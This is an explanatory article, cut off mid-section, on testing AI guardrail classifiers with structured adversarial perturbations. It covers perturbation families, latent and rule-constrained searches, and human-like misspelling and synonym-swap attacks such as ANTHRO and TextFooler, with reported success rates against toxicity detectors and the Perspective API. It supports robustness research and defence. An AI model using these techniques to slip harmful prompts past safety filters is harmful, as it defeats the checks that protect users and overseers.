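# Testing safety classifiers with structured adversarial perturbations

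## Guardrail classifiers and what it means to perturb their input

A guardrail classifier is a machine-learning model that scores a prompt, a response or an image for harm and flags or blocks it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run chatbots and image generators add these classifiers because some users can get past the main model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Developers mostly test guardrail classifiers on a fixed set of labelled examples, but real users misspell, rephrase and translate text, and crop and rotate images, usually out of habit and sometimes to get past the filter. In a structured adversarial test, the tester imitates these changes by taking an input that the classifier gets right, altering it while keeping it realistic and preserving its meaning, and looking for an alteration that changes the classifier's decision.

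Such a test depends on which changes to the input count as perturbations. Image researchers have had a simple mathematical definition for more than a decade, but nobody has an equally good one for text, which most guardrail classifiers take as input.

### What goes in, what comes out, and where the classifier sits

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) writes the guardrail's task as a function of two texts, $(\hat{y}^p, \hat{y}^r) = G_\theta(x, s)$, where $x$ is the user's prompt, $s$ is the main model's response, and $\hat{y}^p$ and $\hat{y}^r$ are the harm labels for the prompt and the response.

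NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that takes a prompt and, if the developer supplies them, an image, a response and a written safety policy. It labels the prompt and the response "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models from Alibaba that add a third label, "controversial", for content that may be harmful depending on the context or the policy. One version classifies the response once it is complete. Another uses a small extra layer to score the response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) while the main model is still producing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), describes a system built at Anthropic to guard the Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

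The Anthropic system is a good guide to where a classifier can sit. Its predecessor had one classifier in front of the main model, for prompts, and one behind it, for responses. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which scores the response together with the prompt that led to it. Human testers then found serious vulnerabilities about half as often: 2 in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000. (Two is a small number to hang a rate on.)

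A classifier can also be built into the main model. While a language model processes text, it represents each input as a vector of numbers called an embedding, and a linear probe computes a harm score from a weighted sum of those numbers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also attributes the interest in probes to their low compute requirements, since they reuse features that the main model has already computed.

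Anthropic's final version is a cascade in which a probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. For that traffic, the decision uses a weighted sum of the two raw scores. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar approach the company uses in some domains, where small, fast classifiers pick out content on a sensitive topic and a slower reasoning model then reviews it. An input that scores below the first stage's threshold never reaches the second, so testing the second stage alone can make the whole system look more robust than it is.

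### The threshold and its two errors

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, write the last step of a guardrail classifier as

$$f(h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $h$ is the embedding of the input, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier flags the input when $f(h)$ exceeds the operating threshold $\tau$. Not every product shows its score. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, compared 19 guardrail models and had to work from bare verdicts, because several commercial services return nothing else. Models that write their verdict as a word do have a probability for that word, but Kang and colleagues saw no clear evidence that it can pass for a calibrated likelihood of harm.

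At any threshold $\tau$, the classifier misses some harmful inputs and flags some benign ones. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering $\tau$ raises both, so the classifier misses fewer harmful inputs but flags more benign ones.

Developers choose the classifier's threshold in different ways. Kezins and colleagues use Youden's J, which picks the threshold with the largest gap between recall and false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues start from the refusal rate users will tolerate. They set thresholds so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the finished system refused 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, calls that 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, although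 the paper counts refusals over all traffic. If nearly all the traffic is harmless, the difference is slight, and the true false positive rate is probably a little lower. NVIDIA ran its model on three general-purpose test sets that it assumes contain nothing unsafe and got false positive rates of 3%, 6% and 0.1%, so the rate for one model at one setting can evidently differ sixtyfold between kinds of harmless material.

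Qwen3Guard shows how much the setting matters. Developers can run it in a strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts it as safe. On one English benchmark of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another, it is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark. But a deployed classifier has to run at a fixed setting, and with either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, just below the 87.0 of the best rival in the comparison.

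To disguise a harmful input, a perturbation has to push its score below the classifier's threshold, so a low threshold makes harmful inputs harder to disguise. But a classifier that flags every input is useless, even though it catches all harmful inputs however they are perturbed. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the threshold and the false positive rate.

Whether a classifier's output is correct also depends on its policy. On the finance portion of the test by Kang and colleagues, recall ranged from 0% to 86% across the 19 models. The lowest-scoring models may well work as intended, but they do not seem to be intended to detect financial misconduct. A tester learns nothing about robustness by perturbing an input that the classifier's policy does not cover.

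### The norm ball

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an adversarial example as a modified input that is similar to the original, by some measure of distance, and that changes the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. For a numerical input $x$ the usual way to make "similar" exact is to add a vector $\delta$ and limit its norm, that is, its size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the input; the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. All the points $x + \delta$ with a norm of at most $\epsilon$ make up the norm ball around $x$, and the attacker's problem is

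$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

The loss $L$ is large when the classifier's output is far from the true label $y$. For a harmful input, raising the loss lowers the score, and the attack succeeds once the score is at or below $\tau$. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives this worst-case loss as one common measure of robustness. Another is the average distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example.

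A typical budget for images, quoted in *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022), is $\epsilon = 8/255$ in the L-infinity norm. A standard digital image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets every value change by up to 8 levels. NVIDIA's model resizes images to 896 by 896 pixels, each with three colour values, so an attacker may change about 2.4 million values at once. The resulting image looks much the same to a person.

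The ball makes the search tractable, because pixel values are nearly continuous and the attacker can follow the gradient of the loss. It also serves as a proxy for label preservation, the requirement that the changed input keep the same true label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the field adopted norms for this second purpose, because replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier. They regard robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

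Text has neither property. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between tokens. The number of edits between two prompts is a poor measure of how much their meaning differs. Deleting the word "not" is one edit and can reverse a sentence, while a faithful paraphrase may share few words with the original. Kezins and colleagues describe finding a tractable, semantically meaningful neighbourhood in token space as an open problem. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) describes a workaround that perturbs the embeddings, which are continuous, and uses a language model to turn the result back into words.

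Work on attacking language models has largely stopped limiting how an attacker may change the prompt. Rando and colleagues see no natural limit on which prompts an attacker may try, because a chatbot should never produce harmful output, whatever the prompt. Guardrail classifiers seem closer to image classifiers, because each input has a true label. If someone edits a harmful prompt until it is harmless, the classifier should let it pass. The limit on edits therefore has to depend on the prompt's meaning, which a norm on the input does not measure. Malware detection has long had the same problem. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that changes to a malicious program need not be small as long as the program still does its damage.

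### The data manifold

Every possible image of a given size is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Almost all of these points are meaningless static. The images that a camera might actually produce lie on or very near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, which is like a creased sheet of paper hanging in a large room. When a face turns slightly towards a window, the image moves along the manifold, so this is an on-manifold change. Adding faint random noise to every pixel moves the image off the manifold, so this is an off-manifold change, even if nobody can see it.

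The manifold is an idealisation. Nobody has an equation for the set of realistic photographs, so a tester who wants to move along it must first train a model to approximate it from examples. Papers also define the manifold in different spaces. Kezins and colleagues use the term for a region of embedding space. They fit a probability density to the embeddings of known harmful prompts and count a point as inside the region when its density is above the 5th percentile.

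The phrase "structured input manifold" has no settled definition. Some authors use it to mean a learned data manifold. Others use it for any set of inputs defined by rules or transformations, such as all rotations of an image up to ten degrees, even if no manifold has been learned. Both senses matter for testing guardrails, and "allowed set" here means the permitted versions of an input in either sense.

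### Perturbation families

A perturbation family is a rule that gives every input its allowed set. It consists of a map $T$ that takes an input $x$ and a parameter $t$ to a changed input, together with a budget $b$ on the size of the parameter:

$$A_b(x) = \{\, T(x,t) : |t| \le b \,\}.$$

For rotation, $t$ is an angle and the budget is in degrees. For misspelling, $t$ lists which characters to change and how, and the budget is a number of edits. For movement along a learned manifold, $t$ is a step in the latent space, the coordinates used by the model that approximates the manifold. The norm ball is also a family, with $T(x,\delta) = x + \delta$ and budget $\epsilon$. Budgets from different families have no common scale, so ten degrees of rotation cannot be compared with three typing errors.

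A perturbation family does not guarantee that the true label is preserved; for example, a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9. The tester has to choose a map and a budget that preserve the label, then check that they did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the family of admissible attacks, along with the input and output spaces, among the things a tester must specify to state the robustness problem formally.

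### Access to the model, and search against chance

The failures a tester can find also depend on how much the tester knows about the system. In a white-box test, as NIST uses the term, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Testers make this strong assumption to measure the system against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box test, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send queries and observe the answers. Gray-box tests fall in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

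Anyone can download Qwen3Guard and compute gradients through it. Some commercial services return only a verdict, so an outside tester cannot tell whether a change moved the score in the right direction. A probe inside a closed model is even harder to test from outside, because testers cannot see the activations it takes as input. A black-box test of one product may therefore find fewer failures than a white-box test of another simply because the tester had less access.

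Finally, a tester can draw changes at random from the allowed set or search it for the worst one. Random changes approximate what ordinary users and equipment do to an input, and *A Roadmap for Big Model* separates such "common corruptions" from adversarial perturbations, which someone constructs to mislead. Random draws estimate the classifier's average performance over the allowed set, while a search estimates its worst. Suppose one allowed variant in a thousand gets a harmful prompt past the classifier. A hundred random draws will miss every such variant about 90% of the time, and the tester may well record that the classifier reliably catches the prompt. An attacker needs only one such variant and has reason to keep looking. Even a determined search can miss attacks that would work. As Kezins and colleagues point out, red-teaming can show that the attacks someone tried failed, but not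 that others would fail too. Ruling out every successful attack within a stated region requires a certificate, which is a proof that the classifier's verdict holds at every point in that region.

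## Defining which changed inputs are allowed

Testers have to build the allowed set before they can search it or prove anything about it. For images and other numerical inputs, they can do this in several ways, from using plain rotations to training a model of realistic images. Structured records come with rules that a valid record must obey. For text, testers mostly rely on lists of permitted edits. They then have to check that each changed text still fits its original label, because researchers who showed changed texts to human readers found that a fair number did not.

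### Transformations with a few parameters

The simplest construction transforms an image using a few numbers, such as an angle, a scaling factor and a shear, which slants the image the way italics slant a letter. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, generated a dataset this way. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, rotated each by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction, scaled it to between 0.75 and 1.15 times its size, and slanted and shifted it. Because they wrote the transformation as a differentiable function, a search can follow the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the angle. It then adjusts a few numbers instead of 784 pixel values.

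A set of allowed inputs defined by a range of angles is easy to describe and easy for another team to rebuild. If the range is too wide, though, some labels can be wrong. An H turned through 90 degrees looks much like a capital I with serifs, and both letters are in the dataset, yet the generating program still records the image as an H. The set also covers only the changes that the tester thought of. Someone who photographs a screen to get a picture past a filter will tilt it a little but will also add glare and a moiré pattern, which a range of angles leaves out.

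### A learned encoder and decoder

To move along a learned manifold, a tester needs a model with two parts. An encoder compresses an image $x$ to a short list of numbers, its latent code, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. The tester encodes the input, shifts the code by $\zeta$ and decodes the result, so the allowed set is

$$A_\eta(x) = \{\, \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x) + \zeta) : \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta \,\}.$$

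The allowed inputs can also be defined by a norm ball in the latent space, where a small step changes a pen stroke or a sleeve instead of adding noise to the pixels. Stutz and colleagues used latent codes of ten numbers and limited the size of the change to $\eta = 0.3$. Their changed images included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar.

A small step in the latent space can still turn a 5 into a 6. To prevent this, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, so the decoder for 5s learned to produce only 5s. A guardrail classifier would need one encoder-decoder pair for harmful images and another for benign ones. But "harmful image" is a much broader class than the digit 5, covering everything from gore to forged documents, and a single decoder would probably reproduce such varied images much less faithfully.

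The quality of the allowed inputs depends on the decoder. Stutz and colleagues concede that some of their decoded letters are malformed and that the decoder clearly limited quality on 56-by-48-pixel photographs of faces. Image generators have improved greatly since 2018, which should help. But even a good decoder rarely reproduces the original image exactly when $\zeta = 0$. A tester should check how the classifier labels this unshifted reconstruction, because if the label is already wrong, the shift in the code did not cause the error. Budgets are also hard to compare across teams, because the same $\eta$, such as 0.3, defines a different allowed set for each trained generative model.

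### A flat patch through the nearest neighbours

A cheaper construction needs no training. It assumes that a curved surface looks flat from close up, as the ground does. The tester takes an input $x$ and the $k$ most similar examples in a dataset, $x_1, \dots, x_k$, and allows points of the form

$$\tilde{x} = x + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i\,(x_i - x).$$

Stutz and colleagues fitted such a patch to the 50 nearest neighbours of each handwritten character. Each image has 784 pixel values, but the patch allows movement in at most 50 independent directions. They used the patch, which they call a crude approximation, to estimate how far a changed image lies from the manifold. Least squares gives the coefficients $\beta_i$ that bring the point $\tilde{x}$ on the patch as close as possible to the changed image, and the remaining distance is the estimate.

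The patch extends without limit, so the coefficients need a budget too. Tran, Ngole Mboula and Starck (2020), in *Manifold Attack*, avoid the problem by allowing only weighted averages of chosen "anchor" examples, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. With three anchors, the allowed set is a triangle. To find the worst point in it, they adjust the weights by gradient steps and correct them after each step so that they still meet both conditions. (They wanted such points for training a more robust network, but a tester could use them just as well.)

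Both versions depend on having many examples close to the input. Where examples are sparse, the patch cuts across the curve of the manifold. For instance, averaging two faces in different poses produces a double exposure instead of a face in an intermediate pose. The neighbours' labels also matter, because if a harmful image has benign neighbours, a weighted average that consists mostly of one of them is benign. For text, the construction works only on embeddings, since averaging two sentences does not produce a sentence.

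### Hard rules

Some classifiers read records, such as loan applications or logs of network traffic. A record has to obey rules to be valid at all: a loan amount cannot be negative, and a debt-to-income ratio has to match the debt and the income. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write all such rules in one form,

$$g(x) \le b,$$

with one inequality per rule. A rule may fix a range for one feature, tie two features together or compare a ratio with a third, as long as $g$ is differentiable. The tester supplies a record, the rules and a budget for the size of the change, and the search returns a changed record. Nishad and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the changed record both flips the verdict and satisfies every rule.

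Counting this way makes a large difference. With an L2 budget of 0.4, a standard gradient attack that ignores the rules succeeded on none of the loan applications, so a tester using only that attack would have thought the classifier close to unbreakable. An attack that took the rules into account succeeded on 45.2%. On traffic from medical devices, the standard attack succeeded on 12.6% and the rule-aware attack on 97.8%. On readings from a water treatment plant, the rates were 32.8% and 91.2%, respectively.

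Often nobody has written the rules down, so Nishad and colleagues also learn them from data. They look for a vector $c$ whose product with every normal record is close to zero. Such a vector describes a fixed linear relation between the features, and they require changed records to respect it. This worked for the water treatment plant, where the average product was 0.0098 for normal readings and 0.1687 for anomalous ones. For loans the average was 0.0033 for both kinds of record, so the learned relation did not separate them, and they used only rules they already knew. The cut-off is also fairly strict. They allow products up to one standard deviation above the average, so if the products follow a bell curve, about one in six genuine normal records would break the rule.

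The same idea suits tool calls, the structured requests a language model makes for another program to act. A tool call usually has a schema, which lists the required fields, their types and their allowed values, and a program can check exactly whether a call follows it. But a rule such as "this field must be one of five words" has no gradient, so the method of Nishad and colleagues does not apply without changes. A tester has to try the allowed values one by one.

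A changed record can satisfy every validity rule and still need a different label. Suppose a lender should refuse an application. Raising the stated income enough could make approval the right decision without breaking any rule, and a classifier that then changes its verdict is correct.

### Misspellings by rule and from real writing

Most programs that misspell text for a test use rules. They take a sentence, a list of edits (swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, drop a letter) and a maximum number of edits, and return the misspelled sentence. TextBugger, a widely used program of this kind from 2018, imitates typing errors. The rules cover only the misspellings their designers thought of, but people also stretch words, hyphenate them and capitalise part of a word to make a point.

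Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected real misspellings instead. Their program, ANTHRO, extracted more than 600,000 human-written variants of words from over 18 million sentences, which came from nine sources chosen to include a lot of abuse. It groups words by sound. An old indexing scheme for surnames, Soundex, keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so Smith and Smyth share the code S530. Le and colleagues extended the scheme to recognise lookalike characters, such as a zero for an O, and to keep more of the opening letters. The allowed set for a word $w$ is then

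$$G_k^d(w) = \{\, w' : S_k(w') = S_k(w),\ \mathrm{Lev}(w, w') \le d \,\},$$

where $w'$ is a spelling that somebody actually used, $S_k$ is the sound code with the first $k+1$ characters kept, and $\mathrm{Lev}$ counts the single-character edits between the two spellings. With $d = 2$, "dirty" yields "dirrrty". A lower $k$ or a higher $d$ retrieves more of the real variants, but also more unrelated words.

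To see which misspellings occur in practice, Le and colleagues generated variants of offensive words with TextBugger and ANTHRO and looked for them in 34 million comments on news sites. They found 7.1% of TextBugger's variants and 55.7% of ANTHRO's. The comparison favored ANTHRO because comments on news sites were among its sources.

They then attacked classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, built on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from 2018 and 2019. They put three cleaning steps in front of each classifier to strip accents, replace lookalike characters and correct spelling. ANTHRO still flipped 73.7% of the initially correct verdicts, and TextBugger 66.3%. The success rates in the paper's summary are higher, 82.7% for BERT and 90.7% for RoBERTa, but those are for a version that could choose from both programs' misspellings, not only ANTHRO's human-written ones.

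The same paper shows that a search can lower a detector's score much more than random changes do. On 200 toxic comments, Google's Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector, scored 0.95. The score fell to 0.82 when random human-written misspellings replaced half the words, and to 0.12 when the combined attack chose the misspellings. Le and colleagues call this score precision, but since the sample contained only toxic comments, it is presumably the share that the detector caught.

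In the tests of meaning and stealth, people compared two misspelled versions of a comment, one by ANTHRO and one by TextBugger, and chose which kept the meaning better and which a human had more likely written. On a scale where 0.5 is no preference and 1 is a unanimous vote for ANTHRO, crowd workers averaged 0.82 on meaning and 0.71 on human likeness. Professional annotators averaged 0.75 and 0.70. The summary reports these results as improvements of over 50% and 40%, apparently measured from the 0.5 mark. The results show that ANTHRO is better than TextBugger on both counts, but they do not measure how many of ANTHRO's texts kept their meaning, because a text can win a comparison by being less garbled than the other.

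A collection like this also ages. People go on inventing spellings, and ANTHRO's sound codes are for English only.

### Rewording

Substituting whole words gives a larger allowed set and a less certain one. The usual safeguard is a similarity threshold: a program may swap in a word only if its embedding, or that of the resulting sentence, is close enough to the original. For freer paraphrases, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, use a definition from logic. Two texts are equivalent if each entails the other, so the allowed set for a query $q$ is

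$$A(q) = \{\, q' : q \Rightarrow q' \ \text{and}\ q' \Rightarrow q \,\}.$$

A language model decides whether each entailment holds. Sharma and colleagues tested chatbots that answer from supplied documents, but the definition also applies directly to guardrails.

The definition is hard to apply during a search. Some of Sharma and colleagues' search methods generate thousands of candidates, too many to check one by one with a language model, so these methods use a similarity threshold during the search and check entailment only at the end. Sharma and colleagues also make one exception by hand. One method appends up to three tokens to the query and leaves the rest unchanged, and they count the result as equivalent, reasoning that such a short addition carries no information. That may be reasonable for their purpose, but it makes the allowed set depend on a decision about the method, and they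 say that its results are not strictly comparable with the others.

Two-way entailment is also not quite the right criterion for testing a guardrail, because it compares only what two texts assert. A toxicity classifier has to judge tone as well, since two sentences can assert the same thing about a person even though only one is abusive.

### The label condition

Whatever the construction, the changed input has to keep its true label. Stutz and colleagues state the condition in terms of probability. If $y$ is the label of the original input and $\hat{y}(\tilde{x})$ is the classifier's verdict on the changed one, then $\tilde{x}$ counts as an adversarial example only if

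$$\hat{y}(\tilde{x}) \ne y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every } y' \ne y.$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of inputs and labels. For a harmful prompt and a guardrail with two labels, the changed prompt must be more likely harmful than not under $p$, and its guardrail score must be at or below the threshold. Nobody knows $p$, so testers instead use the label that most human readers would give.

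*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) gives a mild example of what happens without the condition. One comment, labeled toxic in a toxicity dataset, complains that "incompetent idiots" are running Seattle. An attack program searching for word swaps that would get the comment past a detector replaced that phrase with "capable geeks". The detector classified the new comment as benign, and the program recorded a success. But the detector was right, because the swap had removed the insult, which was the only toxic part of the comment. In another comment, the same family of attacks replaced "imbecile" with "knucklehead", and the detector did fail, because "knucklehead" is still an insult.

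A program that searches for a benign verdict is likely to remove the offence from the input, since that is often the easiest way to lower the score. Similarity thresholds do little to prevent this, because words with opposite meanings tend to occur in similar sentences and so can have similar embeddings.

A change that preserves an input's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical classifier that separates modern from early modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" changes the correct label even though the meaning stays the same.

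### What human readers found

Early attack papers checked their texts with people, but on a small scale. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the synonym-swapping program TextFooler, is typical. It describes a check on 100 sentences per task, in which two judges rated each changed sentence as similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris and colleagues objected to asking about similarity, because two sentences that differ in one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. They instead asked people whether the change had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an older program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

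They then kept TextFooler's search the same but tightened its limits until people did, on average, agree. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, raised the minimum similarity between whole sentences to 0.98, and used a grammar checker to reject new errors.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, tight limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, tight limits |
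|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Some of the successes lost in the drop of 71 to 88 percentage points may have been valid, because limits this tight also forbid many faithful paraphrases. The swaps they still allow can be as small as "film" to "films", which flipped one verdict. The same search on the same model can succeed 93% or 5% of the time, depending on which changes the tester allows. Most of the drop came from the limit on word similarity. When Morris and colleagues removed that limit and kept the others, success on Yelp rose back to 74.6%.

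Loose limits also misled people about which program was better. TextFooler's published success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's, but under identical limits GeneticAttack's search had a slightly higher success rate, at 95.0% versus 91.1% with the loose limits and 12.0% versus 10.6% with the tight ones.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) had 378 people label film and business reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews were untouched, and the others had been altered by one of nine word-swapping attacks and had fooled a classifier. Readers gave 28.14% of the altered reviews a different label from the original's. They also disagreed with the official label on about 11% of the untouched reviews, so the attacks themselves account for roughly 17 percentage points.

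For two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, readers chose the original label only 55.4% of the time, which is close to chance. For four others, including TextFooler, they did about as well as on unaltered reviews, even though Morris and colleagues gave TextFooler low marks for preserving meaning. A review can lose much of its content and still be recognisably negative, so an edit that would change a fine-grained label may leave a coarse one intact. How coarse a guardrail's label is depends on its policy. Clumsy synonyms are probably less likely to change whether a text contains an insult than whether it gives usable instructions.

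Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of words changed and the share of labels preserved, so allowing only a few word changes does not by itself preserve the label.

Readers also suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the changed reviews, against 21.43% of the untouched ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unnatural text is no real threat, because fake news and phishing emails have to convince a person. This argument holds for a filter on social media posts, but it is much weaker for a guardrail in front of a chatbot, where the prompt goes to another model. A prompt that looks odd to people is still dangerous if the chatbot complies with it. Dyrmishi and colleagues themselves make an exception for systems that involve no humans.

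The evidence closest to guardrails comes from Zhu and colleagues, who ran 25 attack recipes against toxicity classifiers and got 936,742 texts that the classifiers labeled benign. Human annotators judged 88.53% of a sample to be still toxic, so the classifiers were right about roughly one text in nine. The researchers then filtered the texts in stages. Removing duplicates and texts with bad grammar or unnatural phrasing left the toxic share near 88%, but a final filter that used two models to check for toxicity raised it to 94.17%.

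### Language models as judges

Human review is slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use a language model to check whether a changed text has kept its label. Zhu and colleagues' final filter, an early example, kept a text only if both a small language model, Mistral-7B, and a specially trained classifier classified it as toxic. Mistral-7B alone was right 76% of the time.

The filter removed about 137,000 of some 402,000 texts, although annotators had judged only 12% of the texts at that stage to be non-toxic. Based on the annotators' percentages, roughly three quarters of the removed texts were still toxic. The removed texts were presumably those whose toxicity is hardest for a model to detect, which are also the ones on which a guardrail is likely to fail. A test set filtered this way may well make classifiers look more accurate than they are.

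Newer judges are more accurate but still make many errors. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares a language model's hate-speech labels with human ones on two sets of machine-written text. The labels differed on 13.6% of 7,838 texts in one set and 12.4% of 900 in the other.

Neither error rate was measured on text altered to get past a guardrail, where errors are probably more common. In one of the searches that Sharma and colleagues ran, the attacking model loses many points whenever the judge rejects its rewording. Such a search favors any text the judge accepts, so it tends to collect texts the judge accepts wrongly. The judge can also wrongly reject a text. If the judge and the guardrail are similar models, both may misclassify the same harmful text as benign, and the judge will then discard a real guardrail failure as a change of label.

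A tester can check the judge by having people read a random sample of the texts it accepts and another of those it rejects. The samples need not be huge, but their size limits what the tester can claim. With 200 texts, the number Zhu and colleagues used at each stage, a share near 88% is uncertain by about four points either way.

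## Searching the allowed set for inputs that flip the verdict

After fixing the allowed set, the tester searches it for an input that the classifier gets wrong. The set is usually too large to try in full, so the tester needs a score for how close each candidate comes to flipping the verdict and a way to keep candidates inside the set. The search can usually follow the gradient of the classifier's loss for images and numerical records, but for text the tester must either do without a gradient or get one indirectly. For some of the simplest image changes, gradient search does worse than ten random guesses, so a tester who finds nothing has to consider whether the search was too weak.

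### Moving the latent code

A latent search looks through the allowed set that a trained encoder and decoder define. With $z = \mathrm{enc}(x)$ as the input's latent code, the tester wants the shift $\zeta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big).$$

In each round, the tester decodes the shifted code, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\zeta$, and moves $\zeta$ a short way in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes $\zeta$ outside the budget $\eta$, the tester projects it back to the nearest point inside. For a harmful image, the search can stop when the harm score falls to the operating threshold.

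With an L-infinity budget, projecting just means clipping each coordinate. Suppose the code has two coordinates, the budget is 0.15 per coordinate and the step size is 0.1. The loss rises when the first coordinate increases and when the second decreases, so the gradient signs are (+, −). Starting from zero, the first step takes $\zeta$ to (0.1, −0.1), which is within the budget. The second takes it to (0.2, −0.2), and clipping brings it back to (0.15, −0.15). A third step with the same signs would end in the same corner. (With an L2 budget of 0.15, the tester would shrink the whole vector instead, to about (0.11, −0.11).)

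Stutz and colleagues ran up to 40 steps from each of five random starting points and stopped at the first flip. With the learned decoders, they also kept every coordinate of the shifted code between −2 and 2, where most codes fall. Without such a limit, a search can reach codes that the decoder turns into nonsense, and a classifier's mistakes on nonsense are of little interest. They found failures on the manifold much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples.

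### Changing the pixels first and projecting afterwards

Some researchers do it the other way round. They search for a small change to the pixels, as in an ordinary norm-ball attack, and then replace the changed image with the nearest one on the manifold. The result also lies on the manifold, but it can be a different point, because the two searches follow different gradients. By the chain rule, the latent search follows

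$$\nabla_\zeta L = J^\top \nabla_{\tilde{x}} L,$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the decoded image and the matrix $J$ records how much each pixel changes when each latent coordinate moves. Multiplying by $J^\top$ discards any part of the pixel gradient that points straight off the manifold. A pixel search keeps that part and may spend most of its budget on it.

Searching in pixel space and then projecting onto the manifold can miss a failure that a search along the manifold finds. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the manifold is the horizontal axis, and the loss rises ten times as fast vertically as horizontally. Starting from the origin with an L2 limit of 1, the pixel search moves to about (0.1, 0.995), which projects back to (0.1, 0). A search along the axis reaches (1, 0). If the verdict flips when the horizontal value reaches 0.5, only the second search finds the failure. On a curved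 manifold, the pixel search can find a failure that the latent search misses, because the projection may land on another fold of the surface, too far away in latent coordinates for the latent search to reach.

Stutz and colleagues got results close to this extreme on their synthetic letters. For each ordinary adversarial example, they looked for the nearest valid letter image, keeping the letter and font fixed and varying only properties such as rotation and scale. The nearest image was almost always the original. A tester who changed the pixels and then projected the result onto the manifold would have recovered the starting point and might have concluded that the classifier had no failures there, although the latent search found some.

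### Searching under rules

Clipping works because the nearest point in a box is easy to compute. Rules that tie features together are harder to enforce, since a tester can repair a bad debt-to-income ratio by changing the debt, the income or both, and each repair may break another rule. Nishad and colleagues therefore include the rules in the search itself. They write the true label $y$ as +1 or −1, take the sign of $f$ as the verdict, and look for the smallest change that flips it:

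$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta) \le b, \quad y \cdot f(x+\delta) < 0.$$

Their method, a version of the augmented Lagrangian, attaches a charge to each rule. The search takes gradient steps that reduce the size of the change plus all the charges. After each step it updates the multiplier $\lambda_j$, which sets the charge for rule $j$:

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j + \rho_j\,(g_j(x+\delta) - b_j)\big).$$

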